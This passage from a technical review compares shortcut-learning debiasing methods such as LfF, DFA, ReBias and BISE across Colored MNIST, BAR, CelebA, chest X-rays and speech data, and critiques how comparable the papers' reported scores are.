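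Lee and colleagues built their own Colored MNIST for DFA, with 55,000 training images instead of 60,000. Their "1%" version has 491 conflicting images, which is 0.9%, and the other versions also fall about a tenth short of their stated share. This would happen if the program chose colours for the conflicting images at random from all ten, since about one image in ten would then get its digit's usual colour. In the "1%" version, each conflicting pair of digit and colour has five or six images on average, compared with six or seven in the 2020 data. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, the BiasEnsemble paper, uses the same data as Lee and colleagues.

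All three papers describe their network as fully connected with three hidden layers, but the layers differ in size. Nam and colleagues used 100 units in each. The BiasEnsemble paper lists 0.494 million parameters for its two networks combined, which fits layers of 100, 100 and 16 units. Three layers of 100 would give 0.513 million. The DFA networks appear to have the same narrow last layer, since the decoder that turns their two vectors back into images takes 32 numbers as input. Nam and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, and the other two papers used 0.01.

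### Colored MNIST scores by paper

The table gives unbiased accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets. The first two papers report averages over three runs, and the BiasEnsemble paper reports averages over five. "Filter" means BiasEnsemble's voting filter.

| Conflicting images | Training | Nam and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | BiasEnsemble paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Plain | 35.34% (0.13) | 35.19% (3.49) | 34.75% (1.68) |
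| 0.5% | LfF | 63.39% (1.97) | 52.50% (2.43) | 63.55% (6.97) |
| 0.5% | DFA | – | 65.22% (4.41) | 68.49% (3.36) |
| 0.5% | LfF with filter | – | – | 69.70% (4.10) |
| 0.5% | DFA with filter | – | – | 71.34% (1.30) |
| 0.5% | ReBias | – | 70.47% (1.84) | 60.86% (1.96) |
| 1% | Plain | 50.34% (0.16) | 52.09% (2.88) | 51.14% (3.12) |
| 1% | LfF | 74.01% (2.21) | 61.89% (4.97) | 76.81% (4.56) |
| 1% | DFA | – | 81.73% (2.34) | 79.99% (2.15) |
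| 1% | LfF with filter | – | – | 81.17% (0.68) |
| 1% | DFA with filter | – | – | 82.11% (0.54) |
| 1% | ReBias | – | 87.40% (0.78) | 82.78% (1.36) |
| 5% | Plain | 77.63% (0.44) | 82.17% (0.74) | 82.82% (0.63) |
| 5% | LfF | 85.39% (0.94) | 80.57% (3.84) | 89.65% (0.49) |
| 5% | DFA | – | 89.66% (1.09) | 89.91% (0.55) |
| 5% | LfF with filter | – | – | 90.04% (0.18) |
| 5% | DFA with filter | – | – | 90.15% (0.48) |
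| 5% | ReBias | – | 96.96% (0.04) | 96.45% (0.17) |

At 0.5% and 1%, the papers' scores for plain training are within two points of each other, despite their different images and networks, but their LfF scores are not comparable. At 1%, LfF reached 61.9% in one paper and 76.8% in another, although both used the same images and learning rate and share several authors. The cause of this gap is unclear, and run-to-run variation is too small to explain it. The BiasEnsemble paper reports the best test accuracy of each run, which could favour a method whose accuracy fluctuates during training, but its scores for plain training and DFA are slightly lower than those of Lee and colleagues.

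With 1% conflicting images, DFA was 19.8 points ahead of LfF in the paper that introduced DFA, but only 3.2 points ahead in the BiasEnsemble paper. With 2%, the lead was 13.8 points in the first paper, but in the second LfF scored 84.2% and DFA 84.1%. DFA's score hardly changed between the papers, so LfF's lower score in the first paper accounts for most of DFA's original lead.

LfF improves on plain training more consistently when conflicting images are rare. When 1% of the images were conflicting, LfF scored 24, 10 and 26 points higher than plain training in the three papers. At 5%, it scored about seven or eight points higher in two of them and 1.6 points lower in the third.

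In the 2020 results, LfF also did slightly better at 1% than two methods that receive the colour of every training image, scoring 74.0% against 71.3% for Group DRO and 67.3% for REPAIR. The lead over Group DRO is only a little larger than the standard deviations of the two scores. Colour labels don't guarantee a good result. In the BiasEnsemble paper, two other methods that train with them, LNL and EnD, scored 49.5% and 49.0%, slightly below plain training.

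### Why ReBias scores so high

ReBias has the highest score at 1% and 5% in both papers that include it. Its biased network detects mainly colour and texture, which suits this data set. ReBias also used a different network from the other methods. The BiasEnsemble paper gave it a four-layer convolutional network instead of the fully connected one, explaining that ReBias needs convolutional layers to restrict what its biased network detects.

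The difference in networks probably accounts for much of ReBias's lead. Nam and colleagues' fully connected network scored 96.4% when they trained it on digits whose colours had no link to the label. ReBias scored 96.5% and 97.0% on data where 95% of the images had the usual colour. A fully connected network would be unlikely to match those scores even if a method removed the shortcut completely.

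Bahng and colleagues tested the same convolutional design with plain training on their digits with coloured backgrounds, and at 99% alignment it did slightly better than ReBias. Testing a convolutional network with plain training on Colored MNIST would show how much of the lead comes from ReBias itself, but neither paper reports that test.

ReBias relies on prior knowledge that the shortcut is a colour, but this helped little on Dogs & Cats, where the shortcut is fur colour. With 1% conflicting images, ReBias scored 48.7%, compared with 48.1% for plain training and 71.7% for LfF.

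### How BAR is built

For BAR, Nam and colleagues looked for actions that people usually photograph in one kind of place. They chose six by inspecting imSitu, a collection of images labeled by action and place. The photographs come from imSitu, the Stanford 40 Actions collection and Google Image Search. The researchers merged some related labels, so hurling, pitching and flinging all became throwing. They also removed drawings, images with plain backgrounds, and images of gestures that didn't fit the class.

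Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged whether each photograph clearly showed the action and whether it showed the typical place, and they drew a box around the part that revealed the place. To count as the typical place, a climbing photograph had to show a natural rock wall. Water had to fill more than 90% of the background in a fishing photograph, and sky had to do the same in a vaulting photograph. The researchers put photographs in the typical place into the training set and the other usable ones into the test set, and discarded the rest.

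The last column gives the standard error for a classifier that is right 60% of the time. The standard error measures how much the classifier's score would vary from one sample of test photographs to another.

| Action | Typical place | Training images | Test images | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | Rock wall | 326 | 105 | 4.8 |
| Diving | Underwater | 520 | 159 | 3.9 |
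| Fishing | Water surface | 163 | 42 | 7.6 |
| Racing | Paved track | 336 | 132 | 4.3 |
| Throwing | Playing field | 317 | 85 | 5.3 |
| Vaulting | Sky | 279 | 131 | 4.3 |
| All | | 1,941 | 654 | 1.9 |

Not every BAR test photograph conflicts with the shortcut. Under the 90% rule, a fishing scene with water across most of the background could still end up in the test set. Nam and colleagues say only that most photographs outside the typical pairs are bias-conflicting. BAR also has no place labels, so nobody can calculate its worst-group accuracy or remove the doubtful cases automatically.

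Some test photographs also show different forms of the actions from those in the training set. Kim and colleagues note that most training photographs of diving show scuba divers or people falling into water against a blue background, while the test photographs show athletes diving from platforms and springboards. A network may misclassify a springboard diver because it has seen few of them, even if it ignores the place. A low score on BAR therefore reflects unfamiliar forms of the actions as well as reliance on the shortcut.

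### BAR scores by paper

The table gives accuracy on test photographs outside the typical places, with standard deviations over runs in brackets.

| Training | Nam and colleagues, original split | Kim and colleagues, 1% conflicting | BiasEnsemble paper, 1% conflicting | BiasEnsemble paper, 5% conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51.85% (5.92) | 35.32% (0.46) | 70.55% (0.87) | 82.53% (1.08) |
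| ReBias | 59.74% (1.49) | 37.02% (0.26) | 73.04% (1.04) | 83.90% (0.82) |
| LfF | 62.98% (2.76) | 48.15% (0.93) | 70.16% (0.77) | 82.95% (0.27) |
| DFA | – | 52.31% (1.00) | 70.33% (0.19) | 83.13% (0.46) |
| Plain, on self-supervised features | – | 60.88% (0.80) | – | – |
| LWBC | – | 62.03% (0.74) | – | – |
| LfF with filter | – | – | 73.36% (0.97) | 83.87% (0.82) |
| DFA with filter | – | – | 73.29% (0.41) | 84.96% (0.69) |

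In a single ranking, plain training from the BiasEnsemble paper would be more than eight points above LWBC and more than seven above the original LfF. Three differences in the experiments probably explain most of these gaps.

One is pretraining. Nam and colleagues and the BiasEnsemble paper both started from a pretrained ResNet-18. The first four scores in the column for Kim and colleagues, including the standard deviations, match those in an early version of the DFA paper by Lee and colleagues. The final version of that paper leaves out BAR. The early version mentions no pretraining, and a score of 35% for plain training is plausible for a network trained from random weights on fewer than 2,000 photographs.

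The training data also differ between papers. The original training set has no conflicting photographs by design, so later papers moved some into it. The BiasEnsemble version has 1,761 aligned photographs and either 14 or 85 conflicting ones. With 14, the best method was only 2.8 points more accurate than plain training, whereas increasing the number to 85 raised the accuracy of plain training by 12 points. For a task like this, finding another 70 conflicting photographs may improve accuracy more than any of these methods.

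The third difference is in the training and the reported score. The BiasEnsemble paper trained for 50,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.00001, while the 2020 runs took about 700 updates at ten times that rate. The BiasEnsemble paper also reports the best test accuracy.

#### LfF's advantage

LfF beat plain training by 11 points in the 2020 paper and by 13 in the early DFA version. In the BiasEnsemble paper, it was 0.4 points behind with 14 conflicting training photographs and 0.4 ahead with 85. LfF probably failed to help with 14 because the biased network, f_B, classified 69.1% of the conflicting test photographs correctly, almost as many as f_D. Its errors were therefore a poor guide to which training photographs needed more weight.

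The voting filter raised LfF's score by 3.2 points, but training LfF for longer without the filter gave about half of that gain. ReBias scored 73.0%, about the same as either filtered method at 1%. According to the paper's main text, LNL and EnD can't run on BAR because they need shortcut labels, but the supplement lists scores of 70.7% and 71.1% for them.

The 11-point gain in 2020 is also surprising because LfF depends on conflicting samples, and that training set wasn't supposed to contain any. Nam and colleagues suggest that LfF helped by giving more weight to relatively hard photographs.

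*Sebra* (2025) provides some support for this. It ranks training images from the most to the least reliant on shortcuts. Once the network gives an image's correct class a high enough probability, the method removes that image from training so that the network can move on to harder ones. It weights each remaining image by p^(1/β), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class and β is a hyperparameter. GCE gives the same weight when q = 1/β.

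To test the ranking on BAR, the researchers trained one network on the highest-ranked photographs and another on the lowest-ranked. The second network was 32.3 points more accurate on the test set. The difference was only 4.6 points when the ranking came from ordinary training, and 0.3 points when the order was random. BAR's training photographs therefore vary widely in how much they help a network recognise actions in unusual places, so a method could improve accuracy by emphasising the less typical ones. But the small difference for ordinary training shows that these photographs can't be reliably identified from a network's learning order alone.

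#### What the features contribute to LWBC

Kim and colleagues describe LWBC as 18.6% better on BAR than DFA, the previous best method. The 18.6% is relative, and the difference in accuracy is 9.7 points. In their table, plain training on the same self-supervised features already beats DFA by 8.6 points.

LWBC scored 26.7 points higher than plain training, which reached 35.3%. Plain training on the frozen features accounted for 25.6 of those points, and the committee and its weights added the other 1.2, or about eight photographs if the test set still had 654. Because BAR is so small, Kim and colleagues started the self-supervised training from ImageNet weights. The networks behind the copied baseline scores apparently didn't start from ImageNet weights, so the comparison with DFA and LfF doesn't isolate the committee's effect.

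It also doesn't separate the benefit of the ImageNet weights from the benefit of the self-supervised training. The researchers would need to run plain training on ImageNet features, without the self-supervised step, on the same split to separate the two. Kim and colleagues recommend plain training on self-supervised features as a baseline for later work, and any new method that uses such features on BAR should have to beat it.

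### Sampling error on BAR

Even within one paper, the size of the test set limits what BAR can show. If a classifier has accuracy p on n test photographs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With only 654 test photographs, LfF's 63% accuracy on BAR in the 2020 paper has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends almost four points either side. The standard deviations in the table don't include this error, because every run is tested on the same photographs. Averaging more runs reduces the effect of random starting weights but not this error.

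Comparisons between two methods are somewhat more precise because both classify the same photographs. The standard error of the difference in accuracy depends on how many photographs only one method gets right. If there are 100 of these among the 654, the standard error is about √100 / 654, or 1.5 points, so a lead of three points, about 20 photographs, would be roughly two standard errors. None of the three papers reports the number that only one method gets right, although anyone with both sets of predictions could compute it in a few lines of code.

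Versions of BAR with conflicting photographs in the training set have even fewer test photographs if the conflicting ones came from the original test set. Moving 85 photographs would leave at most 569 for testing.

Fishing has only 42 test photographs, so each one changes the accuracy for that action by 2.4 points. The 2020 paper's average appears to give every action equal weight, and Kim and colleagues define their measure per class. With equal weights, one fishing photograph moves the average by 0.4 points, compared with 0.15 if all 654 photographs counted equally.

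Accuracy on some individual actions also varied greatly from run to run. In the 2020 paper, plain training scored 59.1% on climbing with a standard deviation of 17.5 points over three runs, while LfF scored 79.4%. If the actions have equal weight, climbing accounts for about 3.4 points of LfF's 11-point gain over plain training. LfF improved accuracy on throwing only from 28.6% to 33.7%, and it did worse than ReBias on diving. Its overall lead over ReBias was 3.2 points, too small to establish which method is better with three runs and 654 photographs.

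### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The newest BAR score is 72.8%, which Ciranni and colleagues reached in 2025 using synthetic images. Their table lists 69.9% for DebiAN, which alternates between training a classifier and training a second network to discover the classifier's biases, and 68.5% for JTT. The lead over DebiAN is 2.9 points, or about 19 photographs on the original test set.

The same table also lists 62.98% for LfF and 62.03% for LWBC, taken from the original papers, which used different training data and starting weights. Comparing these figures directly makes LWBC look a point worse than LfF, whereas it is 14 points ahead in the table by Kim and colleagues. The 72.8% is only about two points above plain training in the BiasEnsemble paper, but that comparison is no more valid.

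*Bias In, Bias Out?* reports high scores on coloured digits in 2026 with a method called BISE. After plain training, BISE searches the network for a smaller part that doesn't rely on the shortcut. One version uses a biased network's predictions in place of shortcut labels, and these predictions closely match the true colours. The data set is BiasedMNIST, the digits with coloured backgrounds from Bahng and colleagues. Their 2019 results for plain training are in the second column.

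| Aligned images | Plain training, 2019 | Plain training, 2026 | BISE without shortcut labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.1% | 88.9% | 95.8% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 75.1% | 92.0% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 66.1% | 90.4% |

BISE outscores plain training in the same paper by a wide margin, from 7 points at 99% alignment to 24 at 99.7%. A second set of BISE scores, labelled "last" and presumably from the end of training, is only 0.4 to 1.4 points lower, so the choice of checkpoint explains little of the gain. But plain training at 99.7% alignment scored 33 points higher than in 2019, so comparing BISE with the 2019 results would greatly exaggerate its advantage.

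The scores are even less comparable with those on Colored MNIST. The network in the 2026 paper needs 415 million operations per image before BISE shrinks it, hundreds of times as many as the small fully connected network in the LfF experiments. With 99% alignment, that larger network scores higher with plain training than LfF or DFA does in any of the 1% rows of the earlier table.

Seo and colleagues reached 93.95% on Colored MNIST in 2026 with edited images. Their score averages aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy, so a classifier that used only colour would score 50% instead of 10%. Plain training scored 50.26% in their work and 50.34% in the 2020 paper, but the 2020 network classified 45% of the conflicting digits correctly, whereas theirs must have classified almost none.

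*Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the name Colored MNIST for digits on backgrounds of only two colours. It trains a network without class labels, freezes it, and tests how well a nearest-neighbour classifier can identify the digit and the colour from its features. Its method raised digit accuracy from 94.7% to 95.6% and lowered colour accuracy from 100% to 70.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The drop in colour accuracy is the more relevant result on this version, because the baseline identified digits almost as well with features that still revealed the colour perfectly. For the same reason, the gap between 95.6% and LfF's 74.0% is weak evidence that the method works better than LfF.

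## Results on faces, medical images, speech and data with several shortcuts

LfF's results are less consistent on data with naturally occurring shortcuts than on coloured digits, but such data are a better guide to how it will work in practice. Researchers add the colours to Colored MNIST themselves, so they know the shortcut and its strength. In CelebA, the link between hair colour and gender was already in the photographs. Most of the blond people are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network that learns to recognise blond hair tends to use gender.

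### Hair colour and makeup on CelebA

Nam and colleagues tested LfF on two CelebA tasks with gender as the shortcut. Each cell gives unbiased accuracy, then bias-conflicting accuracy.

| Training | Hair colour | Heavy makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.25%, 52.52% | 62.00%, 33.75% |
| LfF | 84.24%, 81.24% | 66.20%, 45.48% |
| Group DRO, with gender labels | 85.43%, 83.40% | 64.88%, 50.24% |

Without using gender labels, LfF came within about a point of Group DRO on hair colour. Aligned images account for half of the unbiased score here, so accuracy on those images works out to 88.0% for plain training and 87.2% for LfF. That is a loss of less than one point, compared with almost 30 on Colored MNIST. LfF did less well on makeup, where its accuracy on conflicting images rose by 12 points but remained below the 50% expected from guessing.

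Later tests on hair colour found much smaller gains from LfF. In *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) kept most of the original settings but evaluated on CelebA's test images instead of its validation images, and chose the training epoch by ordinary validation accuracy. Unbiased accuracy was 79.8% for plain training and 80.9% for LfF, a gain of about one point, compared with 14 in the original paper. The gain shrank mainly because plain training did almost ten points better than in 2020. Shrestha and colleagues, as described earlier, also got about 80% from plain training, and slightly less from LfF.

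Worst-group accuracy varies even more between papers. The table includes JTT, the retraining method from *Just Train Twice* (2021).

| Comparison | Plain training | LfF | JTT | LWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 47.2% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| Li, Hoogs and Xu | 37.9% | 43.3% | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 57.6% | 53.0% | 48.3% | – |

In the first row, LWBC uses a self-supervised ResNet-18, while the other three scores come from the larger ResNet-50. LWBC's lead over JTT depends on its self-supervised features, since it scored below JTT with ImageNet features.

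Kim and colleagues also list an unbiased accuracy of 95.6% for plain training in that comparison, which can't be right. If one of the four groups scores 47.2%, the average over the groups can't exceed 86.8%. The 95.6% is probably ordinary accuracy, so the 48.4-point gap they calculate between unbiased and worst-group accuracy is too large.

Yang and colleagues chose all settings by worst-class accuracy, without shortcut labels. JTT scores 33 points lower in their comparison than in the first row. The missing labels explain only part of this gap, because on CelebA this selection rule lowered scores by only about five points on average compared with picking the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy.

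### Chest X-rays from two sources

Luo, Xu and colleagues built the pneumonia data described earlier from two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and NIH. In the version with 99% alignment, 5,000 pneumonia cases from MIMIC-CXR and 5,000 healthy cases from NIH fit the shortcut, while 50 pneumonia cases from NIH and 50 healthy cases from MIMIC-CXR conflict with it. The researchers created this imbalance, but the visible differences between the two sources are real. They converted every image to JPEG so that the file format couldn't become another shortcut. The test set has 400 images for each combination of diagnosis and source.

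The results are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), not accuracies. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen pneumonia image a higher pneumonia score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. Aligned AUC compares pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR with healthy images from NIH. Conflicting AUC compares pneumonia images from NIH with healthy images from MIMIC-CXR. Balanced AUC is the average of the two. A network that recognised only the source would have an aligned AUC of 100%, a conflicting AUC of 0% and a balanced AUC of 50%.

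The last column of the table measures how well a network detects pneumonia when both images in a comparison come from the same source, which the other measures don't show. It is calculated from the AUC over all test images, which averages four equally common kinds of comparison: aligned, conflicting, and one within each source. The column gives the average of the two within-source comparisons. The other figures come from Luo, Huang and colleagues, who later added JTT and Ada-ABC to the methods compared.

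| Method | Aligned | Conflicting | Balanced | Same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 99.03% | 4.93% | 51.98% | 66.4% |
| JTT | 97.02% | 19.54% | 58.28% | 70.5% |
| LfF | 77.50% | 64.38% | 70.94% | 72.8% |
| DFA | 69.33% | 75.48% | 72.40% | 72.6% |
| Pseudo bias-balanced learning | 72.40% | 77.61% | 75.00% | 74.4% |
| Ada-ABC | 75.11% | 81.20% | 78.15% | 77.8% |
| Group DRO, with source labels | 74.30% | 85.18% | 79.74% | 79.7% |

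Pseudo bias-balanced learning is the 2022 method of Luo, Xu and colleagues. It uses the biased network's predictions as source labels b and trains f_D on

p(class) ∝ p(class | b) × exp(f_D's score for the class).

If b is correct, a training image from MIMIC-CXR has a 99% chance of showing pneumonia. The first factor already accounts for this, so f_D gains little by learning it from the image. The method drops the first factor after training.

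LfF raised balanced AUC by 19 points, while JTT raised it by six. But LfF's aligned AUC fell by 21.5 points, and Ada-ABC's fell by 23.9. Most of this loss comes from the networks no longer using the source, since same-source AUC rose under every method. LfF raised it by about six points, so the network became better at detecting pneumonia, but by much less than the 19-point gain in balanced AUC. Over three runs, LfF's aligned and conflicting scores had standard deviations of 11 and 9 points, so its reliance on the source varied considerably between runs.

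When more images conflict with the shortcut, the choice of method matters less. At 95% and 90% alignment, LfF, DFA, pseudo bias-balanced learning and Ada-ABC all had balanced AUCs between 77.0% and 80.5%. LfF scored 17 to 19 points higher on conflicting images than on aligned ones. This could mean that it had partly learned to link each source to the opposite label, but Group DRO shows the same pattern, so the conflicting images may simply be easier to classify.

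The best evidence for LfF on medical images comes from a third collection, PadChest, which was not used for training. On 400 pneumonia and 400 healthy cases, LfF's AUC was 73.9% after training at 99% alignment, compared with 60.8% for plain training. At 95% alignment, the scores were 88.6% and 68.6%. DFA reached 61.7% at 99% alignment, although its balanced AUC on the original sources was slightly higher than LfF's. Group DRO scored about 90% at every alignment level.

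These comparisons have two weaknesses. The validation set contained equal numbers of all four kinds of image, so choosing checkpoints with it required knowing the shortcut. The two papers also describe different training setups. The 2022 paper describes a frozen pretrained network with new layers on top, while the 2024 paper describes fine-tuning but lists the same scores as the 2022 paper for plain training, LfF and DFA. If Luo, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the network only for the methods they added, part of Ada-ABC's lead may come from the fine-tuning.

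### Gender, chest drains and age

Luo, Huang and colleagues also tested weaker or less clear-cut shortcuts. Three of the four tasks are to detect a collapsed lung, and the fourth is to use an abdominal scan to predict heart disease within a year. Each cell gives the conflicting AUC, then the AUC over all test images. For chest drains, the first figure is the AUC without drains.

| Task and shortcut | Plain training | LfF |
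|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, mostly men | 77.2%, 83.8% | 77.5%, 83.5% |
| Collapsed lung, mostly women | 76.1%, 82.9% | 79.1%, 83.2% |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 75.3%, 81.4% | 72.8%, 79.8% |
| Heart disease, age over 60 | 34.5%, 72.4% | 62.1%, 61.8% |

The gender shortcut did little harm under plain training, and LfF changed little. Chest drains treat a collapsed lung, so a useful classifier has to detect the condition in patients who don't have a drain yet. LfF made detection in these patients slightly worse.

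On the heart task, LfF nearly doubled the AUC on conflicting cases but lowered the overall AUC by more than ten points. Age is a real risk factor, so suppressing it removes useful information. A developer would have to decide whether age should count as a shortcut. The score on conflicting cases is also imprecise because the test set contains only 25 younger patients with the disease.

### Emotions in speech

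*EMO-Debias* compares 13 debiasing methods on recognising emotions in speech. It uses two data sets, one of podcast recordings with eight emotions and one of recordings of 91 actors with six. For each emotion, the training data was adjusted so that one gender had about 20 times as many recordings as the other. The podcast set, for example, has 3,357 angry recordings of men and 167 of women, but 218 fearful recordings of women and 10 of men. The test sets keep their original mix. Every method trains a small classifier on frozen features from one of two pretrained speech models, WavLM or XLSR.

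Annotators often hear more than one emotion, so a label might be 70% anger and 30% sadness. *EMO-Debias* therefore weights the loss for each emotion j by its share y_j of the label:

GCE = Σ y_j (1 − p_j^q) / q.

LfF gives each recording a single weight, based on both networks' cross-entropy over the whole label, whereas the focal-loss rule of Vandenhirtz and colleagues gives each emotion its own weight. If f_B assigns 0.8 to anger and 0.1 to sadness, anger gets a weight of 0.32 in f_D's loss and sadness gets 0.93.

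Mixed labels make LfF's weights less distinct because even a perfect prediction has a nonzero loss. For a label of 70% anger and 30% sadness, the cross-entropy of a perfect prediction is 0.61. If f_B predicts this label perfectly and f_D has a loss of 1.2, the example's weight W is 0.34, whereas an easily classified green 7 has a weight near zero.

The table gives the gap between men and women in the true-positive rate, the share of recordings with a given emotion in which the classifier detects it. The study combines the gaps for all emotions by taking their root mean square.

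| Training | Gender labels | Podcasts: WavLM, XLSR | Actors: WavLM, XLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 0.19, 0.18 | 0.28, 0.25 |
| LfF | No | 0.18, 0.14 | 0.27, 0.25 |
| Focal-loss weights | No | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.27, 0.27 |
| DFA | No | 0.18, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.21 |
| Reweighting by gender | Yes | 0.08, 0.07 | 0.17, 0.14 |
| Equal numbers of each gender | Yes | 0.09, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 0.52, 0.53 | 0.64, 0.68 |

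Reweighting by gender reduced the podcast gap with WavLM to 0.08, the same gap as plain training on data with equal numbers of men and women. The biased-network methods barely changed it. With XLSR they did better on podcasts, but DFA's macro-F1, the average across emotions of a score combining precision and recall, fell from 0.41 to 0.36. Adversarial training also uses gender labels, to try to remove gender from the features, but it more than doubled the gap.

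*EMO-Debias* names LfF as one of the two most robust methods and says it improved every fairness measure on both data sets with both speech models. But in the printed scores, several of LfF's fairness gaps are equal to those of plain training. The paper also calls reweighting's macro-F1 comparable to that of plain training, but on the podcast data it was lower, at 0.37 against 0.43 with WavLM and 0.36 against 0.41 with XLSR.

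LfF's results may be weak because gender only partly predicts emotion in the podcast data. Men supply most of the angry, disgusted, happy and neutral recordings, so knowing that a speaker is male still leaves four likely emotions. A network that relied only on gender would have a fairly high loss even on typical recordings, and its losses would not clearly separate aligned recordings from conflicting ones.

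### When the data contain two shortcuts

Each test so far has involved one shortcut. To test two at once, Li, Hoogs and Xu made Multi-Color MNIST, in which the left and right halves of the background have different colours. The left colour matches the digit in 99% of the training images and the right colour in 95%.

If the two colours vary independently in 60,000 images, about 600 images have an unusual left colour, and about 570 of these still have the usual right colour. f_B learns the stronger shortcut, the left colour, and has a high loss on the 600. f_D therefore trains mostly on these images, where the right colour still gives the correct digit 95% of the time. About 3,000 images have an unusual right colour and could train f_D not to rely on it, but they get small weights because f_B classifies nearly all of them correctly from the left colour.

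The results match this explanation. The table gives accuracy on each kind of test image.

| Training | Both colours usual | Only right unusual | Only left unusual | Both unusual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100.0% | 97.1% | 27.5% | 5.2% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% | 52.0% |
| DebiAN | 100.0% | 95.6% | 76.5% | 16.0% | 72.0% |

LfF replaced one shortcut with the other. Its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 98.6% when only the left colour was unusual but fell from 97.1% to 4.7% when only the right colour was. Someone who tested f_D only for the left colour would conclude that LfF had worked almost perfectly. When the researchers used f_B to sort images into aligned and conflicting, it was 100% accurate for the left colour and no better than guessing for the right colour throughout training.

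In DebiAN, their own method, the network that looks for biases, called the discoverer, divides the images of each class into two groups. It minimises

−ln |P₁ − P₂|,

where P₁ and P₂ are the classifier's average probabilities for the correct class in the two groups. A penalty discourages it from putting nearly all images in one group. The classifier then trains with a weight of 1 + g on each image, where g is the probability that the image belongs to the group with the lower average. Because the two networks take turns, the discoverer can find the right colour when the classifier starts to rely on it. Even so, DebiAN classified only 16.0% of the images correctly when both colours were unusual.

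Li, Hoogs and Xu also trained networks to recognise ten kinds of scene in photographs from the Places collection and tested them on photographs from LSUN. Nobody had identified a shortcut in advance. Plain training scored 79.3%, DebiAN 80.0% and LfF 71.1%. LfF can apparently do substantially worse than plain training when the training data have no single dominant shortcut.

Methods other than LfF also exchange one shortcut for another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others, both on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, the car images described earlier. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that standard tests can miss this because they check only for known shortcuts.

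Researchers still don't know when the exchange happens. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to reduce several shortcuts in transformers, suggests that adding a weak shortcut may make a network rely less on a strong one, but leaves their interaction as an open question. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that when methods edit suspected shortcuts in the training data, any set of edits covers only some of them. It also points out that identifying the shortcut is impossible in general without group labels or other outside information, because two different causal explanations can produce the same training data.

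### A broad independent comparison

Yang and colleagues compared methods on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, then trained the best combination with three random seeds. LfF's worst-group accuracy averaged 52.9%, the lowest of the 17 methods in their main table, compared with 59.9% for plain training.

LfF beat plain training on two of the 12 data sets, tied on one and did worse on nine. On Waterbirds it scored 75.0%, six points higher than plain training. More than half of its average deficit comes from CivilComments and CheXpert. On CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments, LfF scored 42.2% and plain training scored 63.2%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, LfF scored 13.7% and plain training scored 41.7%.

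The average is a harsh test of LfF because many of these data sets have other problems, such as rare classes or groups missing from the training data. Yang and colleagues identify a spurious correlation in only four of them: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and a set of chest X-rays from multiple sites. On these four, LfF averages 62.6% and plain training 64.7%, a smaller deficit than across all the data sets.

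Simpler methods that retrain only the final classifier on balanced data did better, averaging 65% to 66% over all 12 data sets, even though the groups were unknown and they could balance only the classes. Larger pretraining data sets also consistently improved worst-group accuracy. According to the 2024 survey, however, it is unclear how to reduce shortcuts when fine-tuning pretrained networks.

Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-class precision. Precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-class precision is the lowest such share across the classes. In medical diagnosis, lower precision could mean more false alarms.

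### Finding an unbiased part of an ordinary network

BISE, the method from *Bias In, Bias Out?* described earlier, leaves the weights of the trained network unchanged and removes whole neurons or filters:

1. Give each neuron or filter a number m, initially zero. The network keeps the unit if m is at least zero and removes it otherwise.
2. Attach a second classifier to the network's features and train it to recognise the shortcut.
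3. Adjust the numbers so that the remaining network predicts the class well but the second classifier finds it harder to recognise the shortcut.
4. Keep training the second classifier, so that it continues to detect any information about the shortcut that remains.

For C classes and a share ρ of aligned images, the classification loss gives each aligned image a weight of 1/(Cρ) and each conflicting image a weight of (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)). With ten digits and 99% alignment, these weights are about 0.1 and 90. Their ratio is 891, the balancing factor calculated earlier.

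The standard version needs a shortcut label for every training image, as Group DRO does. It uses the labels both to set the weights and to train the second classifier. The weights matter more for accuracy. On digits with coloured backgrounds at 99% alignment, pruning with the weights alone reached 96.0%, and adding the second classifier's term raised this only to 96.1%. Pruning with neither reached 91.9%, compared with 88.9% for the original network.

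On CelebA, BISE raised unbiased accuracy from 76.5% to about 90% with shortcut labels and to 87.5% without them. Pruning with true labels also removed about two thirds of the parameters and more than halved the computation per image, whereas LfF leaves f_D at its original size.

BISE also raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on the text dataset CivilComments from 59.6% to 80.4%, the same as Group DRO. Without a validation set to choose the best pruned network, it reached only 67.9%.

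BISE prunes a trained network, so it can keep only what plain training has already learned. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 99% alignment, the pruned network averaged 23.1% accuracy, below the original's 26.9%. Fine-tuning it with the weighted loss raised this to 42.4%, but the result was no longer just a part of the original network. On Multi-Color MNIST, pruning improved average accuracy only from 58.2% to 60.3%, and fine-tuning raised it to 70.6%. When both colours were unusual, the fine-tuned network classified 13.7% of the images correctly, while the best score in the paper among methods trained only on biased data was 24.1%.
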